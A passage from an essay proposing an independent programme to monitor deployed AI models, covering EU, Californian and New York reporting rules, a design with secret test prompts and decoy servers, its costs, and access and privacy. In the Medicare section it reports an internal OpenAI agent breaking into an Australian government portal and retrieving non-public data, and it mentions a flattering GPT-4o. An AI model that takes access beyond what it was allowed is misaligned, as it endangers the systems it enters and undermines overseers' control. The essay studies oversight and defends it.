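The incident databases come closest to a permanent public record, but they don't measure how much people use AI. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. If use also doubled, AI became no more dangerous per conversation. If the increase came from journalists paying more attention, AI may even have become safer. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on total use, which would make it possible to calculate the rate of reported incidents.

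### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "post-market monitoring", but companies monitor themselves. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider of a high-risk system must collect data on its performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants, but not normally general-purpose chatbots.

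Most of the rules for high-risk systems aren't in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

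Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulations, instead lists monitoring and incident reporting as applying to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. Both could be right if companies already have to monitor this AI but the requirements for it do not yet apply, which would leave them little to check against. The European Commission has until September 2027 to issue its guidance on monitoring plans.

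According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance services, providers will have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities once the reporting rules apply. They will have 10 days if someone has died, and 2 if the incident is widespread or especially severe.

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. All providers have to document how they built and tested a model, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, which is the closest thing in the Act to independent monitoring. But this power is for investigations, and the Act doesn't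 require the Commission to keep a continuous record.

The AI Office will need enough people to use its powers. The recitals to the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, call for enough permanent expert staff. They also give the office up to four months to tell national authorities whether it will act on a request about an AI system it supervises.

In the United States, California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also have to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 under the terms agreed when the governor signed it in December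 2025.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a substantially modified frontier model. This requirement is unlikely to cover a new system prompt or a faulty server, although either can change what customers receive.

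### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was researching medical spending with an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

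OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. After another 29 days, the company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later.

On 15 September the agency confirmed that the vulnerability existed, so it had been open for at least 88 days. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email, so the government's procedures were slow too.

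Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The article dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents put it in June. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them that week. The company later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

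The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But for almost three months anybody else could have found the weakness, and the agency couldn't fix the weakness because it didn't know about it. If the agent had reached patients' records, the delay would have been far more serious.

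OpenAI did report the breach, and without its review Australia might never have learned of it. But the company also decided how far back to look, when to tell the government and what to include. It spoke publicly about another case, which it calls the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had published a story. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment.

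Australia's government aims to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make such a standard law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents.

Hourly tests of OpenAI's public endpoints would have missed the breach, because the agent wasn't public. But its requests reached a government server, so Australia's inquiry is also examining why the country's security agencies didn't detect the intrusion themselves.

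### A design

An independent programme could begin with 40 endpoints from many providers and 10 finished products, such as chatbots and programming assistants. It would need the products as well because the 2026 faults in Claude Code didn't affect the model behind the endpoint.

A very cheap check, such as tracking log probabilities, could run every hour on each endpoint. Once a day, the team would also send a fixed set of 500 prompts, made up of 300 questions with checkable answers and 200 open-ended prompts, such as a message from someone who describes a reckless plan and wants encouragement. The team would not need to predict everything that might go wrong with the answers.

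Suppose a model gets 80% of the 300 questions right. If successive days are independent, chance variation in the daily score has a standard deviation of at most 2.3 percentage points. Allowing one false alarm a year across all 40 endpoints, the formula for sudden changes gives these approximate delays:

- One or two days for a fall of 10 points.
- 11 days for a fall of 3 points.
- More than three months for a fall of 1 point.

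The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days, so daily tests would have produced just a handful of readings, enough to detect a large change in the answers but not a subtle one.

The team should keep the questions secret. To show later that it hadn't altered them, it could publish a cryptographic hash on the first day. This is a short code calculated from the file, and in practice changing even one character would produce a different code. Each year the team could replace 50 of the questions, after running the old and new ones together for a few months, as Scripps did with its analysers. It could then publish the old questions so that other people could check them for mistakes.

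The company still sees the prompts in every request, so the team could hold back another 100 questions and send them only once a year. If a model improved much more on the daily questions than on the reserved ones, the company might have trained on the daily set. With only 100 reserved questions, the gap would have to be at least about nine points to stand out clearly from chance.

Most requests should come from ordinary customer accounts opened by different people in different countries. The programme should send requests at random times that are hard to predict, because American air was worse on days when polluters could expect the air monitors to be off. One account should carry the programme's name. If it consistently got better answers than the others, the company might be giving the programme special treatment.

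*The team should archive every raw answer*, along with the date, settings and account. This matters more for AI than for ozone because ideas about what counts as harm change. If people had stored ChatGPT's answers throughout 2024 and early 2025, they could have graded the archive for flattery after the flattery episode to look for earlier signs. They could also have regraded old answers each time they switched to a new grader. Forty endpoints would produce about 7.3 million answers a year, which at roughly 4 kilobytes each would fit on a cheap memory stick.

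The public reports should give the share of replies that the software rejected, divided into refusals, errors and unreadable answers. They should also include the scores with and without those replies.

A second team should measure some of the same endpoints with its own prompts, accounts and grader. Both teams should also run reference models with public weights on their own computers.

The programme could run decoy servers to detect agents that have no public endpoint. Each would look like a small statistics site, with a deliberate weakness and no real data. A break-in wouldn't show whose agent was responsible, or even that it was an AI. Establishing either would require agents to carry identifiers, which Stein and colleagues recommend. If operators of real websites agreed to share suspicious logs, the programme could monitor many more sites than it could with decoys.

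### What it would cost

The estimate below assumes a typical prompt of 500 tokens and a typical answer of 1,000, priced at $5 and $25 per million tokens respectively. Each prompt and its answer together cost 2.75 cents. These prices are higher than the $3 and $12 that Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, but answers from models that reason at length could cost several times more.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
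|---|---|---|
| Hourly checks | 40 endpoints at $2.20 | $88 |
| Daily prompts | 40 endpoints, 500 prompts | $201,000 |
| Finished products | 10 products, 10 accounts each, $30 a month | $36,000 |
| Long tasks for agents | 10 models, 50 tasks, four times a year, $50 a run | $100,000 |
| Reference models and graders | 8 rented processors, 6 hours a day, $3 an hour each | $53,000 |
| Decoy servers | 20 at $500 | $10,000 |
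| New questions and expert checks | A fixed budget | $200,000 |
| Second team's measurements | A quarter of the measuring costs above | $100,000 |
| Staff | 8 in the main team and 4 in the second, at $200,000 each | $2,400,000 |
| Total | | About $3.1 million |

Salaries make up more than three quarters of the total. If the prices of the daily prompts and long tasks tripled for both teams, the total would rise by only about a quarter. The programme would still cost about nine times as much as the Scripps carbon dioxide measurements did in 2013, partly because monitoring AI requires new questions and someone has to work out each year which systems have replaced the old ones.

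The estimate leaves out legal disputes, which could be expensive, and assumes that the programme can hire suitable people. When the government announced its new regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age.

To last, the programme would need commitments of perhaps ten years from at least two funders that decide separately. An endowment of about $77 million would pay for it indefinitely at a return of 4% after inflation. AI companies could easily afford this, but Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A compulsory levy might work if an independent body collected and distributed the money, because no company could then threaten to withdraw its share.

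### Access, privacy and the right to test

A company sees millions of real conversations, while the programme would see only answers to its own 500 prompts, so the company's data are much better for finding rare problems. But Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find faults in their own systems, and OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before reporting it. An outside record could shorten delays like Anthropic's if the prompts happened to reveal the fault, and better access to company data would help in cases like the Medicare breach.

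Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could get such data from AI companies. Britain's statistics office already receives combined figures from payment companies and has legal powers to demand data from businesses. AI companies could similarly report total use, use by industry, hours of downtime and how often their systems operate other software. Because the companies would supply these figures, an independent programme could check only a few of them, such as downtime.

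Privacy limits what anyone should collect. The programme would avoid most privacy problems by writing its own prompts, but it would then learn little about what people ask. Some researchers have asked users to donate their conversations, but people are probably less willing to donate those about illness, crime or despair, so harm in them would be easy to miss. Companies could instead analyse conversations with methods that hide users' identities, then publish the totals.

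Even with secret prompts, companies may tune their models for the general kind of question that a monitoring programme asks. This can benefit users, for example if a company makes its model less flattering in every conversation because someone measures flattery. It is a problem only when scores improve more than ordinary behaviour does, and the reserved questions and unnamed accounts would give the team a chance of noticing that.

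Terms of use are a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI's 2023 terms, for example, banned automated collection of answers except through its developer API. Staff could type prompts into the finished products by hand, but that would be slow. A company might still close accounts it found suspicious, which would leave gaps in the record.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing AI systems in good faith, provided the testers follow rules for disclosing what they find. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop people who misuse the systems from claiming the same protection. Researchers could appeal if a company closed their accounts.

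If the company knew from the start which accounts belonged to researchers, it could treat them differently. A university or regulator could keep the list of these accounts and reveal one only after the company had suspended it. The company would then have to restore the account, and the researchers would replace it with a new one that the company couldn't recognise.

Companies could go back on a voluntary promise, so a law would protect a ten-year record better. Stein and colleagues want governments to protect outside investigators, pay for some of their work and give them access to data that isn't public. They also report that when governments promised full confidentiality to companies in other industries, commercial interests came into conflict with public safety. A government that funds a monitoring programme should therefore guarantee in the contract that the team can publish its readings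 without approval from the companies or the government.
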